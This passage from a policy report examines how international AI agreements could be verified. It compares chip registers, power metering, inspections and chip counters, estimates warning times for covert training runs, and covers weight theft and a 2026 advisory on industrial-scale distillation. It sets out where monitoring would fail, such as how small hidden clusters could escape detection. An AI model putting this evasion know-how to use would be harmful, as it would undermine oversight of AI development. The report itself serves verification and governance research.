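| Chip sales records | The owners of most chips | In use, though a full register does not exist |
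| Electricity records | Separately metered clusters from about 16 H100s | Utilities use similar methods, but not yet for AI |
| On-site inspection | A cluster of any size, if inspectors choose the right building | Possible now |
| Power meter at a declared centre | Undeclared training | Tested only in simulation |
| Counters built into chips | How much each chip computes | No working prototype |

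Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. Secure counters would take chip companies 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. Other papers give shorter estimates for simpler equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre is less than two years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

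### Warning time in three cases

The board and the scientists who advised on denaturing mostly expected a nuclear violation to take a year or more. The time a forbidden training run takes depends on the number of chips. If each H100 manages 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run of C operations on *n* chips takes:

days = C / (n × 3.5 × 10¹⁹)

| H100s or equivalent | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
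|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9½ months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Lower-precision arithmetic could halve these times, while training the finished model for particular tasks would add to them.

**A new secret cluster could give anywhere from no warning to about 18 months.** In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI took 122 days to install 100,000 H100 chips in a disused factory in Memphis. If a secret project could build that fast, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about five months from the start of construction with 100,000 chips, or over a year with 10,000. Nearly all of that time would be warning if satellites spotted the construction, but there would be no warning if nobody noticed it.

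Random inspections can give a long warning of a slow run. Suppose inspectors spread their visits evenly and have a 95% chance of finding a two-year run before it ends. The chance that they find it within *t* years is then about 1 − 0.05^(t/2). They would have an even chance of finding it within five or six months, which would give about 18 months' warning. The chance of at least a year's warning would be 78%. This is as good as the board hoped for, but it depends on the violator needing two years.

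If a country put a declared cluster to forbidden use, other nations might get anywhere from no warning to about nine months. The building and the chips would already be there, so only the computing would take time. On 100,000 H100s, a meter that needed a day to detect training would give two days' warning of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, four weeks' warning of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and about nine months' warning of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. Inspectors who came once a month could miss the two shorter runs entirely. But inspectors who controlled the power supply could stop a run in minutes, whereas the board's year of warning was meant to give nations time to rearm. The host government could still expel the inspectors, but that would be a clear danger signal.

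**The theft of a model's weights usually gives no warning.** A model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry in 27 minutes. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so there is no gap in the accounts as there is when uranium goes missing. The company may find out later from its computer logs, or it may never find out.

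### Guarding the weights

Barnett and colleagues judge that weight security needs significant effort before it is ready. The consultancy Gladstone AI found that today's leading data centres are vulnerable to model theft, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. One of Gladstone's founders feared that owners might be unable to upgrade dozens of new sites to the necessary standard. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that protecting weights from foreign states would require security nobody has yet achieved.

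Plan A, a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, has a more drastic remedy. The United States and China would move nearly all their chips to jointly monitored data centres, with outgoing connections so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades. For a two-terabyte model and a limit of twenty years, the connection could carry only about 25 kilobits a second, slower than an old telephone modem. That is roughly 800 tokens of text a second, which might be enough for an isolated research site but not for a public service with millions of users. A larger model would allow a faster connection, but probably still one too slow for such a service.

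A thief would need many chips to use a stolen model on a large scale, so chip registers and electricity records might eventually reveal the theft. By then the thief would already have the dangerous capability.

### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer of the new model doesn't get the stronger model's weights but saves much of the work of producing good training data. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that since at least late 2024 they had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's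 knowledge, and had greatly shortened their development times.

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure how much distillation matters across China's AI industry.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to its scale and to companies evading access restrictions and breaking the terms of use. They date DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models it used. This discrepancy may be careless drafting and does not undermine the rest of the advisory, but a government that wanted to dispute the evidence could cite it.

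Confirming distillation requires proof of what the buyer did with the model's answers, a weakness that the board tried to avoid in its danger signals. The agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions used far more heavily than one person could manage, but a busy lawful customer might produce the same pattern. Only the company selling access can see the pattern. The public warning came almost two years after the campaigns began, long after DeepSeek had released R1, one of the models in question.

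A developer who uses distillation still has to train the new model, which produces some physical signals. But distillation lowers the amount of computation needed, so the cluster can be smaller.

### How long AI will stay conspicuous

Belfield argues that training the most advanced models takes such large and expensive sites that governments can hardly overlook them. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the plan's designers expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips. They think a government that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

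That decade is an estimate of how long it would take to gain a lasting lead over monitored projects that have far more chips. A single training run could take much less time. If the missing chips were 1.5% of the 20.2 million and performed like H100s, there would be about 300,000 of them, and together they could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three months. One country would probably hold only some of them, but even a tenth of them could complete it in under three years.

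Koopmanschap and Barten agree that governments can track new chips, because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. A secret chip factory would also be easier to find than the cluster it supplied. But they expect that as training needs less computation, the search for hidden clusters will fail first. Plan A accepts the same limit, predicting that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, rivals will no longer be able to make an agreement that works without trust.

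At the central estimate of algorithmic progress, the computation needed for a given result falls tenfold about every 27 months. A capability that now takes 10,000 H100s, which fill a site visible from space, would take 1,000 in a little over two years and 100 in four and a half, if each run lasted equally long. The likely range for the fall from 10,000 to 100 is about three to eight years, and better chips would shorten it. Secure counters in chips would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, and by then clusters might already be too small for satellites to find.

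The company or country that first reaches a new capability will probably still need a conspicuous site, so satellites and chip records should continue to give some warning of the most advanced work. They will give much less warning of developers that reach the same capability a few years later.
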